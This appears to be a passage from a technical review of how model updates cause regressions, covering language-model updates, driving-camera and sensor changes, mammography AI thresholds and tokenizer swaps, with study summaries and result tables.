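Angioni and colleagues' alternative generates attacks during training and makes the comparison on the altered images. It also uses the more robust new classifier as a second model to match. On average, it lowered ordinary flips by 1.00 point but robustness flips by only 0.18 points, and the share of images open to attack rose by 0.29 points. Generating an attack for every training image takes more computation, although they used a fast one-step method. The small average drop in robustness flips suggests that they are hard to remove.

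### Updates to language models

Sheng and Lu found the same pattern in more recent work on language models. In the updates they studied, the older models solved 43 to 125 of 164 programming problems, and each newer model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. On a larger set of programming problems, the older models solved 121 to 296, and the newer models failed 17 to 40 of those. These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off step-by-step reasoning where it was available, so the rates may differ for current frontier models.

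When a model initially solves only 43 problems, the share it no longer solves after an update is an uncertain estimate. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that share only for tests on which the model initially got a minimum number of answers right.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to individual questions before and after further training in almost 30 cases. Losses were low to moderate overall, but larger on questions about culture and general knowledge. Performance in mathematics and logic often improved greatly. Larger models generally lost less, though no single factor explained the results of heavy reasoning training.

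They corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. If two versions each score 70% on questions with four options, the correction estimates that 10% of each version's answers are lucky guesses. A lucky guess followed by an unrelated error would account for flips on 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, of the questions. This assumes that the questions one version guesses on are unrelated to those the other guesses on. If both versions guess on the same questions, three quarters of the old version's lucky guesses become wrong, which produces flips on 7.5% of all questions. The correction may therefore leave some chance flips in the results.

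These cases are also not purely (c). Harmon and colleagues gave the untuned models a few example questions to teach them the answer format, and used chat templates for other models where available. Some apparent losses came from output format. After training on code, some models put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software had trouble finding them. The models may have kept the knowledge, but a downstream program that requires a plain answer would still fail.

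Remedies that work on smaller models do not always work on larger ones. Harmon and colleagues found that blending old and new weights did not reliably prevent losses. For two of the three models they tried, mixing in even a small share of the original weights hurt performance. They suspect that the old and new weights differed more than in earlier experiments where blending had worked.

Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old model in service and sending it the 10% of requests most likely to have flipped. This requires running two models and gives up some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three combinations they highlight produced a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points, or about three of the 164 programming tasks. They chose the warning signal after seeing the results, so a real deployment might do worse.

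*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) takes a narrower approach for models that answer questions about images. It leaves the answering model unchanged and adds only the option to decline, with a threshold calibrated on separate images to limit how many correct answers are lost. The system can therefore get worse only by withholding correct answers, but it also misses the other improvements that retraining could bring.

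### Whether flips concentrate in rare cases

If flips were spread evenly, a negative flip rate of 6% would make about 12 correct answers wrong in a slice of 200 cases, far fewer than the 100 or more in the earlier example. None of these experiments measured the flip rate in a slice chosen because it was rare, but several provide indirect evidence.

Flips are somewhat more common when the old model was uncertain. Yan and colleagues found this for images, although uncertainty did not clearly separate the flips from the other cases. Sheng and Lu measured how often the old model had lower confidence in a randomly chosen lost answer than in a randomly chosen kept one, which would be 50% by chance. The figure was 74% to 84% on a broad multiple-choice test, depending on the update, but only 44% to 64% on the 164 programming tasks. A test suite containing only cases where the old model was uncertain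 would therefore miss many of the losses in programming.

Benkert and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of rarity. They used 15 classes, cut the training images for about half of them from 500 to 100 each, and cut the test images for the others from 100 to 10 each. Most test images therefore came from classes with few training images. The negative flip rate rose over successive rounds, whereas it had fallen with balanced classes. This fits the idea that rare training cases are less stable, but they report one rate for all classes, and they changed the test set along with the training set. In another experiment, with eight artificial classes of equal size, randomly selected training examples produced flips scattered across the whole test set.

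Losses can also differ greatly between named slices. *CapTrack* (2026) measured average scores, not flip rates, before and after further training, including training for legal work. Performance across languages fell most, by up to 29.4% for Llama models, while Gemma models were largely unaffected.

### Why the remedies are harder to use after an input change

Positive-congruent training and the methods built on it compare the old and new versions of a model on the same input. After a camera change, the old version needs the old camera's image and the new version needs the new camera's, so developers must have each scene in both formats, even just to count negative flips. They could record with both cameras on one vehicle or render each scene twice in a simulator.

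With stored text, pairs are easy to make, but the outputs may be hard to compare. A language model's output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, and two models' vocabularies may differ. Sheng and Lu could compare two Mistral models token by token because the newer tokenizer only added 768 tokens to the end of the old list. They could not compare Llama 2 and Llama 3 this way because their tokenizers are unrelated. Developers can still compare the final answers, but these provide much less detail for training.

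Weight blending works without paired inputs, but only if the weights in the old model correspond to those in the new one. In a language model, each token has its own row of weights, and after a change of tokenizer the same row may belong to a different token. Averaging the old and new rows would then combine the weights of unrelated tokens.

Paired inputs also cannot restore a distinction that the new input has lost. In the earlier braking example, suppose the old version gave hazards a braking score of 1 and shadows 0. Hazards and shadows look the same to the new sensor, and 0.1% of the patches are hazards. The new version must therefore give every patch the same score, and 0.001 has the smallest average squared difference from the old scores. With a score that low, the car would not brake for hazards, even though training had matched the old version as closely as the new input allowed.

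## Experiments with changed cameras, sensors and image processing

Two recent studies used driving simulators to render the same scenes through an old and a new camera, then moved trained models to the new camera. Other experiments changed an upstream model, the software that opens image files, or the X-ray machine in a clinic. Most of these experiments belong under (b), but some retrained the model and belong under (a).

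### Converting new images for an old driving network

One way to handle a new camera is to leave the old network alone and convert the new images into old ones. In *Automated Generation of Transformations to Mitigate Sensor Hardware Migration in ADS* (2024), von Stein, Wang and Elbaum do this with a method called PreFixer. Both cameras first ride on the same car and record pairs of images. A second network, the converter, then learns from the pairs. It compresses the new camera's image into entries from a learned dictionary of visual patterns, and uses these to rebuild the picture the old camera would have taken. Training minimizes

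loss = |*M*(*x̂*) − *M*(*x*<sub>old</sub>)| + ‖*x̂* − *x*<sub>old</sub>‖ + dictionary error,

where *x*<sub>old</sub> is the old camera's image, *x̂* is the rebuilt one, and *M* is the steering angle that the old network chooses for an image. The first term penalizes rebuilt images that would make the old network steer differently. The second penalizes differences between the pixels, and the third penalizes the error from replacing parts of the compressed image with dictionary entries. The old network's weights never change. After training, engineers can remove the old camera and put the converter between the new camera and the old network.

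The old network had learned to steer from 145,521 simulated images. Von Stein and colleagues tested it on ten 100-meter roads, chosen partly for their difficulty, and it could drive all of them with its original camera. They then simulated four replacements: a fisheye lens with a wider view, a lens that kept objects in focus up to 100 meters instead of 1,000, a lower-resolution camera and a higher-resolution one. They tested each method 25 times on each road. The table gives the range of average distances across the four cameras. Its results for PreFixer and fine-tuning (further training from the old weights) are for 50,000 new images.

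| Method | Old network | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| PreFixer | Kept | 87.2 to 93.0 m |
| Hand-designed image conversion | Kept | 84.4 to 90.0 m |
| Fine-tuning on new images | Retrained | 71.8 to 82.5 m |
| Retraining on old images converted to look new | Retrained | 37 to 64 m |

The last two rows belong under (a) because in both, the retrained network failed on roads that the old version had completed. But the network was fine-tuned on only about a third as many new images as the old one had received originally, and increasing the number from 5,000 to 50,000 added 17.7 meters to the average distance driven. Von Stein and colleagues did not train a network on a full set of new-camera images, so their results don't show how much full retraining would preserve. The averages also don't show how the failures were distributed across roads. On 100-meter roads, an average of 90 meters could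 mean that the car stopped ten meters short on every road, or that it finished nine roads and failed at the start of the tenth.

Retraining on converted images worked worst for the higher-resolution camera, with which the car covered only 37 meters. The conversion enlarged the old images without adding detail, so the network trained on less detailed images than it had to drive with. This may explain the result, though von Stein and colleagues offer only the general explanation that the network trained on an approximation of the new camera's images.

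PreFixer's converter takes less time to train than the original driving network, which took 7,596 minutes. Training the converter took 134 to 225 minutes with 5,000 pairs and 811 to 4,340 minutes with 50,000. The longest of these runs took 57% of the original network's training time, although the abstract gives the maximum as half the time of training a new network. The converter adds about 7 milliseconds per image, which is manageable for a camera that takes 15 images a second but may be too much for a car with little spare computing power.

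For three of the four cameras, 5,000 pairs were enough to match or beat the best alternative. However, at 15 images a second, 5,000 images cover less than six minutes of driving, and 50,000 cover about 56 minutes. Waymo's search for unusual situations kept 0.03% of its driving data. At that rate, 56 minutes of driving would include about one second of unusual situations. A converter trained without images of a certain object might rebuild it from the patterns of more familiar objects, and its average loss would hardly change. Von Stein and colleagues leave the reconstruction of rare features, such as extreme lighting, to future work.

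### Moving the cameras to a different vehicle

A carmaker may also put the same cameras on a vehicle of a different shape. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) simulated every scene from two sets of six cameras at once, one placed as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras were closer together and 50 centimeters lower. Traffic, weather and camera type were identical, so only the viewpoint differed.

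They tested six detectors that locate objects such as cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. The table gives mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100. "Converted images" are SUV recordings that software re-rendered from the subcompact's viewpoint.

| Detector | SUV version on SUV | SUV version on subcompact | Retrained on converted images, on subcompact | Retrained on subcompact images, on subcompact |
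|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 51.6 | 29.7 | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| PETR | 46.8 | 14.9 | 35.1 | 43.6 |
| StreamPETR | 57.5 | 17.3 | 44.8 | 52.7 |
| BEVDet | 44.2 | 29.4 | 29.5 | 41.9 |
| BEVFormer-S | 59.5 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| BEVFormer | 63.3 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 61.1 |

When detectors were not retrained, the new viewpoint harmed some severely and others much less. Embacher and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's robustness to the way it collects image features for fixed positions on a map of the surroundings. PETR and StreamPETR instead adjust the positions of possible objects step by step, and those adjustments seem to fit the training cameras too closely.

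The first and last columns provide the cleanest direct evidence here. Even after full retraining on the new cameras' images, every detector scored 2.2 to 5.5 points lower than its SUV version. One such difference could be due to chance, but all six go the same way. Embacher and colleagues point out that a nearby car hides more of the street from a lower camera. If this explains the lower scores, part of the old performance depended on information that the new cameras don't receive.

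To convert the recordings, the software learned a three-dimensional model of each scene and rendered it from the new viewpoint. This required labeled boxes around the moving objects and about an hour and a half of training per scene, or more than 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes. On average, retraining on the converted images recovered 10.7 of the 18.5 points that separated the unchanged detectors from the fully retrained ones. BEVDet, however, gained only 0.1. The rendering itself may explain this, because it lowered BEVDet's score even when the viewpoint stayed the same. After training on images re-rendered from the original SUV viewpoint, BEVDet scored 24.6 on ordinary SUV images, compared with 44.2 after training on ordinary ones.

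StreamPETR's average error in locating the objects it detected doubled from 0.61 to 1.22 meters with the new viewpoint, and retraining on converted images reduced it to 0.63. But its detection score was still 7.9 points below that of the fully retrained version, a gap that a developer who checked only the location error would have missed.

Two of the seven object classes are rare, with ambulances making up 0.9% of the labeled objects and buses 1.1%. Mean average precision gives every class equal weight, so it is much more sensitive to rare classes than the share of correct answers. Still, a drop of 3.5 points, the average loss after full retraining, could mean a loss of 3.5 points in every class or about 24 points in a single one. Embacher and colleagues publish no scores by class. Since both sets of cameras recorded the same scenes, others could use the public dataset to calculate these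 scores and count the flips.

Both studies leave lidar to future work. Von Stein and colleagues note that two lidars on one car can interfere with each other, which makes paired recordings harder to collect. A patent application, *Domain Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Data* (2023), describes converting old training data for use with a sensor that has a new model number, position or firmware version. It shows that developers have considered that a firmware update alone might make old recordings unsuitable, but it is weak evidence that the conversion would preserve rare behavior.

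### A new camera detector and an old fusion model

The changed input can also come from another model. In *RegTrieve*, Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2025) experimented with a system that combines a camera and a lidar. One model draws boxes around objects in the camera image, and another does the same in the lidar data. A filter keeps boxes that overlap, and a fusion model merges them into the final detections. Cao and colleagues replaced only the camera detector. They did not retrain the fusion model, for which this is a case of (b).

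In one update, the YOLOv5 detector replaced the Cascade R-CNN detector. System-level regression errors, meaning errors that the old system had not made, came to 2.64%. In the other update, a fully trained Cascade R-CNN replaced a copy that had gone through the training data only once. Although this was an obvious improvement, system-level regression errors still came to 1.01%.

RegTrieve reduces these errors by running both detectors and estimating, for each image, which one to trust. Beforehand, it stores the old and new detectors' losses on the training examples. For a new image, it looks up similar training examples and calculates *d*, the new detector's loss on them minus the old detector's. The old detector's weight is

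*λ* = Φ((*d* − *μ* − *γσ*)/*σ*),

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of this difference over the stored examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the new detector did unusually badly on similar examples, *λ* is close to 1. Developers choose *γ*, and a lower value favors the old detector. When the two detectors draw nearly the same box, the system uses the old one's version with probability *λ*. The losses can come from the detector alone or from the whole system, including the fusion model.

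| Update | Regressions without RegTrieve | With RegTrieve | F1 score without | F1 score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN to YOLOv5 | 2.64% | 1.70% to 1.76% | 84.60% | 84.36% to 84.41% |
| Brief to full training | 1.01% | 0.78% to 0.80% | 83.01% | 83.02% to 83.26% |

RegTrieve removed about a third of the regressions in the first update and about a fifth in the second, with little loss in F1 score, which combines the share of real objects that the system finds with the share of its detections that are real. A cruder method that kept many of the old detector's boxes cut the regressions in the first update further, to 0.80%, but lowered the F1 score more, to 82.7%. RegTrieve requires keeping the old detector running, which takes more computing power.

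Cao and colleagues' main experiment used a different system, in which one model transcribes a spoken question and another answers it. Fewer than 20% of the system's regressions resulted from a regression in the transcription model. In one update, further training cut the transcription model's average word error rate from 31.17% to 17.08%. No transcript got worse by more than the threshold for counting a regression, so testing that model alone would have found no regressions. But the quality of the final answer fell sharply for 1.90% of the questions.

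Retraining the fusion model might help, but it can only improve how the model uses the inputs it receives. *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a detector with a small fusion network that engineers can retrain without changing the larger networks for each sensor. In that design the lidar network proposes the objects, so if it misses one because too few laser points hit it, retraining the fusion network cannot recover it.

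### Image decoding, resizing and color conversion

Two programs can open the same image file and produce slightly different pixels. The common JPEG format stores an image as a combination of wave patterns, and a decoder calculates the pixels from them. *RobustMQ* (2023) traces the differences to the way each software library performs this calculation. Some libraries use a faster version that may reduce image quality, according to *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment. A mismatch can arise when developers train a model with one library and deploy it on a device that uses another.

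Resizing can have a larger effect on small objects. Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness values 0, 0, 0 and 200, where the last pixel is a distant light. A program that halves the row by keeping the first pixel of each pair returns 0 and 0, losing the light. A program that averages each pair returns 0 and 100. Programs also differ in how they convert color. Video equipment often stores brightness separately from color, while most networks train on red, green and blue values.

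*SysNoise* reports that a model's accuracy drops when the decoder differs from the one used in training, which is evidence of kind (b). Researchers can also test retraining with the benchmark in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021). It provides a standard set of photographs processed with three decoders and six resizing methods, changing one step at a time. It includes both training and test images, so a developer can retrain a model on the new processing and measure how much of the lost accuracy it recovers.

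### Mammography and the threshold for flagging

Kelly and colleagues' earlier comparison of two X-ray machines used stored images. In 2023, they also ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal screening at two London services, without letting it affect patients' care. They had used images from 2016 to set the threshold for flagging examinations. The AI's recall rate, the share of examinations it flags for follow-up, was far higher than intended, so they raised the threshold and left the model unchanged.

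| | AI, first threshold | AI, new threshold | Human first reader, same two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 6.7% | 3.8%, then 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 10.0% | 5.3%, then 4.7% |

The AI still distinguished breasts with cancer from healthy ones about as well as before. The probability that a breast with cancer scored higher than a healthy one was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, using a comparable definition of cancer. The main problem was therefore the threshold. Kelly and colleagues attribute this problem to differences between the 2016 and 2023 data, but do not separate the effects of equipment from those of changes in the women screened. Recalibrating by raising the threshold can only remove flags, so it may make the AI miss cancers it previously flagged. The trial included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to reliably measure a small increase in missed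 cancers.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one version of a commercial AI on 22,673 examinations from three types of machine in a Swiss screening program. After they adjusted for age, breast density and medical history, the average score was 6.4 on the Philips machine, 15.8 on the GE and 16.6 on the Siemens. They then compared a single threshold of 23 with a separate threshold for each machine.

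| Machine | Own threshold | Flagged, single threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Screening-detected cancers flagged, single threshold | Same, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 23.5% | 12.9% | 60 of 62 | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 30 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 16 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 21 of 33 | 25 of 33 |

Separate thresholds lowered the overall share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7%. The number of flagged cancers rose by two in total, with four more on the Philips machine and two fewer on the Siemens machine, so recalibration itself caused negative flips. These results may somewhat overstate the benefit because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same examinations they used to test them.

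Even with its own threshold, the AI missed 8 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found with the Philips machine. The AI had been trained mostly on images from other manufacturers' machines, and Blum and colleagues suspect it needs more training on Philips images. They did not test this, and they mention image processing and image quality as other possible causes.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, concludes that AI's effect on recall rates seems to depend on the threshold and on how clinics settle disagreements between readers, rather than on the algorithm. The London results largely fit that view, but the Philips results show its limits, because the scores on that machine did not separate cancers well from other cases, and changing the threshold could not make up for that.

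### Adapting the input, adapting the model or retraining fully

None of these studies compared all three approaches on the same task. Von Stein and colleagues found that adapting the input worked better than fine-tuning with the same number of new images. Keeping the old weights also makes failures easier to trace, because the network's output is unchanged whenever the converter reproduces the old image exactly. However, the car gains little from a better camera. In the higher-resolution test, the converter reduced each image from 270 × 480 pixels to the old 108 × 192 before the driving network received it.

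Developers can also replace only the part of the model closest to the sensor. NCCR Robotics (2020), a Swiss research network, describes a detector whose front end was replaced with one for thermal cameras or event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete images. The new front end contained 5% to 8% of the model's parameters, and training it took about 5% of the time needed to train the whole detector from labeled data. The adapted detector's average scores were competitive with the original's. The later layers keep their old weights, but an old behavior survives only if the new front end produces the features that behavior depends on. Average scores don't show whether it does so in rare cases.

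Full retraining worked best in Embacher and colleagues' experiment. On the subcompact, detectors trained on its own images scored 3.0 to 12.4 points higher than those trained on converted images. Full retraining is also the most expensive option. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), which covers the maintenance of driving networks, describes collecting training data with a new sensor as extremely costly and slow. Retraining also does not guarantee a full recovery. *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems* (Wang and Machida, 2025) uses the term "imperfect retraining" for cases in which retraining fails to fully restore a system made up of several models.

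The ranking could be different for rare cases. A converter keeps the weights that learned the old behavior, and a rough reconstruction of a rare object may be enough to trigger it. A fully retrained model has to learn the behavior again from the examples available from the new sensor. But a converter trained on less than an hour of driving may erase the object. Testing this would require paired recordings of rare cases and a separate score on them for each approach.

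## Experiments with changed tokenizers and prompt formats

A new tokenizer, such as the one Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, is the language-model counterpart of a new camera. Researchers can isolate a tokenizer change better than a camera change because they can run any stored text through both the old and new tokenizers.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

A tokenizer has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building the vocabulary, starts with very small units and repeatedly joins the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, adding each joined pair to the vocabulary until it reaches a chosen size. Frequent words become single tokens, and rare words stay split into several.

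*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer may split into "dog" and "s" while another has a single token for the whole word. A model using the first tokenizer can reuse what it learned about "dog" but has to combine it with the plural ending. A model using the second has to learn "dogs" separately. Small changes in spelling can also change how a word is split. Llama 3.2's tokenizer has one token for "doctor" but splits the typo "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro".

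For each incoming token, the model looks up a row of weights, called an embedding, and all later calculations use those rows. When the vocabulary changes, tokens in both the old and new versions can keep their rows, but the rows for removed tokens become useless and added tokens have no row. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, found that Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo share about 71,000 tokens, out of roughly 130,000 in each vocabulary. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports that Pythia, an older model, has smaller overlaps of 33% with Llama 3's vocabulary and 6% with Gemma's.

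Even an embedding row that carries over may work less well with the later layers than before. If the old tokenizer split "dogs" in two, those layers learned to combine "dog" with "s", and they now receive a single row they weren't trained on.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models from scratch, each with a different existing tokenizer. The vocabularies ranged from 259 tokens for ByT5, which reads single bytes, to about 256,000. Each model had about one billion parameters outside the embeddings and trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and 15% each Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The models had the same design, the same order of training documents and the same starting weights, including the embeddings of tokens they shared. Any two of them can therefore stand in for the old and new versions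 in a case under (a), without the other changes that usually come with a new release.

The test began with 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers translated into the other four languages. The researchers added 64 questions on mathematics and science. They then altered the questions in ways that real text varies, for example with typos, missing accents or a foreign keyboard, for a total of about 5,000 test items. For each kind of alteration they calculated

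relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions.

A model that falls from 90% to 45% has a relative drop of 50%.

| Alteration | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese written in Latin letters | 60% | 46% (ByT5) | 67% (GPT-2, GPT-4o) |
| Farsi written in Latin letters | 55% | 40% (Gemma 2) | 68% (Qwen 3) |
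| English in styled characters, such as circled letters | 53% | 11% (XGLM) | 61% (Comma, mBERT) |
| Farsi with optional vowel marks | 41% | 21% (TokenMonster) | 60% (Llama 3.2) |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | 28% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 43% (Tekken) |
| Turkish spelling errors | 22% | 4% (TokenMonster) | 41% (mBERT) |
| English spelling errors | 14% | 6% (ByT5) | 24% (Tekken) |

The average drop in accuracy can be large even when changing the tokenizer would matter little. With styled characters, thirteen of the fourteen models lose between 51% and 61% of their accuracy, so a switch among those thirteen tokenizers would make little difference. Turkish spelling errors have a much smaller average effect, but the drop is ten times as large with one tokenizer as with another.

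Typos and similar noise caused a larger average drop in the other languages (21%) than in English (15%). For example, a misplaced space turns the Turkish "gün sayısı" (number of days) into "güns ayısı", which Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits into four fragments with little meaning. But changes in word form, including contractions such as "Google's" for "Google is", caused a larger average drop in English (24%) than in the other languages (4%).

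TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, 17%, although its 32,000 tokens came only from English text. The drops for the other thirteen tokenizers were between 22% and 27%. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster does well because it splits a word the same way whether or not the word is capitalized or follows a space. But its model also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 76% against an average of 84%.

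The ranking of the other thirteen is uncertain. Three models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and different random seeds had average drops of 24%, 26% and 27%, which covers more than half the range among those thirteen. Drops in single categories varied more with the seed. For formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code common in science, the drop ranged from 9% to 19%.

Model size had little effect on the average drop, which was 26% at 300 million and one billion parameters and 22% at seven billion. The amount of training text was another possible explanation, because the same number of tokens covers more text when the tokens are longer. The model with ByT5's tokenizer was trained on 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with XGLM's was trained on 477. When the researchers retrained four models on identical text, the average drop stayed about the same, although the drop on scientific notation rose from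 36% to 51% for Gemma 2's tokenizer.

On unaltered questions, the model with XGLM's tokenizer averaged 86% over the seven groups of questions, and the one with Qwen 3's averaged 88%. In one of the five languages, however, the first model answered 35 of 40 questions correctly (88%) and the second answered 28 (70%). (The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether this language is Turkish or Chinese.) Switching from the first model to the second would therefore have raised the average but caused at least seven negative flips in that language. This is one of the largest differences among the 91 possible pairs of models, so chance probably exaggerates it.

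### Why English tests show so little

Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Beyond Text Compression*. They trained models with six tokenizers at two sizes, about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, mainly on English web text. The choice of tokenizer made almost no consistent difference on English tasks. The larger models' average scores on reasoning tests ranged from 54.7 to 56.3, and the ranking of tokenizers at the small size did not reliably predict the ranking at the large one.

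The differences were larger and more consistent in translation. After further training on translations between English and Czech, German, Russian or Chinese, the larger models' error scores ranged from 6.8 with the multilingual Aya 23 tokenizer to 9.6 with GPT-2's. The small model with Aya 23's tokenizer scored 8.7, better than the large model with GPT-2's. The second-best tokenizer, Phi-3-mini's, has only 32,000 tokens and was built mainly for English, so a tokenizer could do well without a multilingual vocabulary.

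The two studies' results are consistent because they mostly tested different kinds of text. Lotz and colleagues' English tests use clean, ordinary sentences, which all six tokenizers handle well. Altıntaş and colleagues' models also scored similarly on clean English questions, with twelve of the fourteen at 93% or higher. The differences appear in other languages, misspelled words and technical notation. A developer who compares an old and a new tokenizer only on standard English tests is therefore likely to miss the kinds of text where the change matters most.

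Both studies used small models by current standards, and Lotz and colleagues trained each model only once. Neither measured negative flips directly.

### Giving an existing model a new tokenizer

Training from scratch is expensive, so developers may prefer to keep the old weights, give the new tokens provisional embeddings and continue training. A simple way to create the embeddings is to cut each new token with the old tokenizer and average the rows of the pieces:

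*e*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) = (1/*n*) · [*e*<sub>old</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *e*<sub>old</sub>(*s*<sub>n</sub>)],

where *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> are the old tokens that make up the new token *t*. The new row for "dogs" would be the average of the rows for "dog" and "s". An average ignores order, however. If the old tokenizer cut numbers into single digits, new tokens for "123" and "321" would start with identical rows, and only further training could separate them.

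*Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of remapping in an early study of when to switch tokenizers. In federated learning, a model trains on text that stays on users' phones, so developers cannot use that text to build a tokenizer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues started with a tokenizer built from Wikipedia, let the partly trained model generate text, and built a better tokenizer from the generated text. The model got worse immediately after the switch and then recovered with training. In a run of 5,000 training rounds, switching after 1,000 was too early because the generated text did not yet resemble the users' text, and switching after 4,000 left too little time to recover. The first problem is specific to their method, but the second applies to any developer who changes the tokenizer late in training. Their models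 had only 14 million parameters, so these exact round counts don't carry over to larger models.

More recent work confirms that the starting embeddings matter. *BuzzASR* (2026) replaced the tokenizers of speech recognition models for 17 languages, with three training runs per language for each method. The median character error rate was 7.4 when the new embeddings were derived from the old ones and 15.1 when they were random. Keeping the old tokenizer and adding the new tokens at the end did no better than random embeddings, at 15.7. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites earlier findings that replacing or substantially changing a tokenizer requires extensive further training to avoid losing performance.

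### Arithmetic after a change of tokenizer

Numbers are a special problem because tokenizers split them by different rules. Mistral NeMo's tokenizer splits "1234" into four single digits, while Llama 3's splits it into "123" and "4". The first needs 10 number tokens, and the second has 1,110, one for every string of one, two or three digits.

Goddard and Fernandes Neto swapped tokenizers without any retraining. For each token missing from the original model, their method approximates the token's embedding in the donor model (the one the new tokenizer comes from) as a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few tokens that both models share. It then uses the same coefficients to combine those shared tokens' embeddings in the original model. All weights outside the embedding tables stay the same, so these results belong under (b).

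| Change | Numbers cut the same way? | General knowledge, before and after | Arithmetic word problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's tokenizer into Mistral NeMo (12 billion parameters) | No | 64.5%, 62.2% | 55.9%, 14.6% |
| Mistral NeMo's tokenizer into Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | Yes | 72.0%, 70.6% | 82.6%, 78.0% |

In the first case, the model lost about three quarters of its arithmetic score, while its general knowledge hardly changed. When the tokenizers' rules for splitting numbers differed, the altered models often gave single-digit answers to problems with larger numbers. The second case supports the explanation that number splitting caused the loss, although it also involved a different model that was better at arithmetic to begin with.

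Goddard and Fernandes Neto write that a little further training helps with arithmetic. But their table of results after further training omits arithmetic, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance it recovers.

### Other languages and following instructions

That table does contain a regression in other languages. Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model Qwen 2.5's tokenizer and then trained it on two billion tokens of English text, which makes this a case of (a). Its general knowledge score ended at 37.3%, slightly above the original 36.7%. Its score on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 40.9% to 34.3% after the swap. The English training did not reverse this loss, and the score ended at 33.9%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

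Data in the affected language may help. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) added more than 80,000 Ukrainian tokens to the tokenizer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Its method trains the new embeddings to reproduce the old model's internal behavior, which takes a few hours of GPU time. The average score on tasks such as choosing an answer recovered to 77.27, compared with 78.18 originally. On tasks that require writing text, the score recovered to 11.81, compared with 12.68 originally, which is a larger relative loss.

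Models now commonly recover most of their average performance after a tokenizer change. *TokAlign++* reports that Pythia models regained 98.6% of their original performance on average after 1,000 training steps with a new vocabulary, but only 96.2% with Llama 2's vocabulary.

Developers who retrain a model with a new tokenizer cannot compare the old and new versions token by token if the two tokenizers are unrelated, as the earlier comparison of Llama 2 and Llama 3 illustrated. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) instead compares the probabilities of stretches of text that begin and end at the same place under both tokenizers, and training penalizes any difference. Suppose the old version gives the token "123" a probability of 0.06. The new version reads single digits and gives "1" a probability of 0.5, then "2" 0.4, then "3" 0.3. The product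 of these is also 0.06, so the two versions assign this stretch the same probability.

The paper's experiments replaced the tokenizers of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) with Qwen 2's. In "plain" retraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a set of instructions and answers, while "matched" retraining uses the comparison with the old version instead.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, plain | Llama, matched | Gemma, original | Gemma, plain | Gemma, matched |
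|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 62.4 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 56.9 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions | 76.6 | 65.6 | 76.3 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 53.2 |
| Exam questions in English | 36.6 | 33.9 | 37.1 | 42.1 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Exam questions in Chinese | 40.2 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| Average of seven tests | 59.3 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 55.1 |

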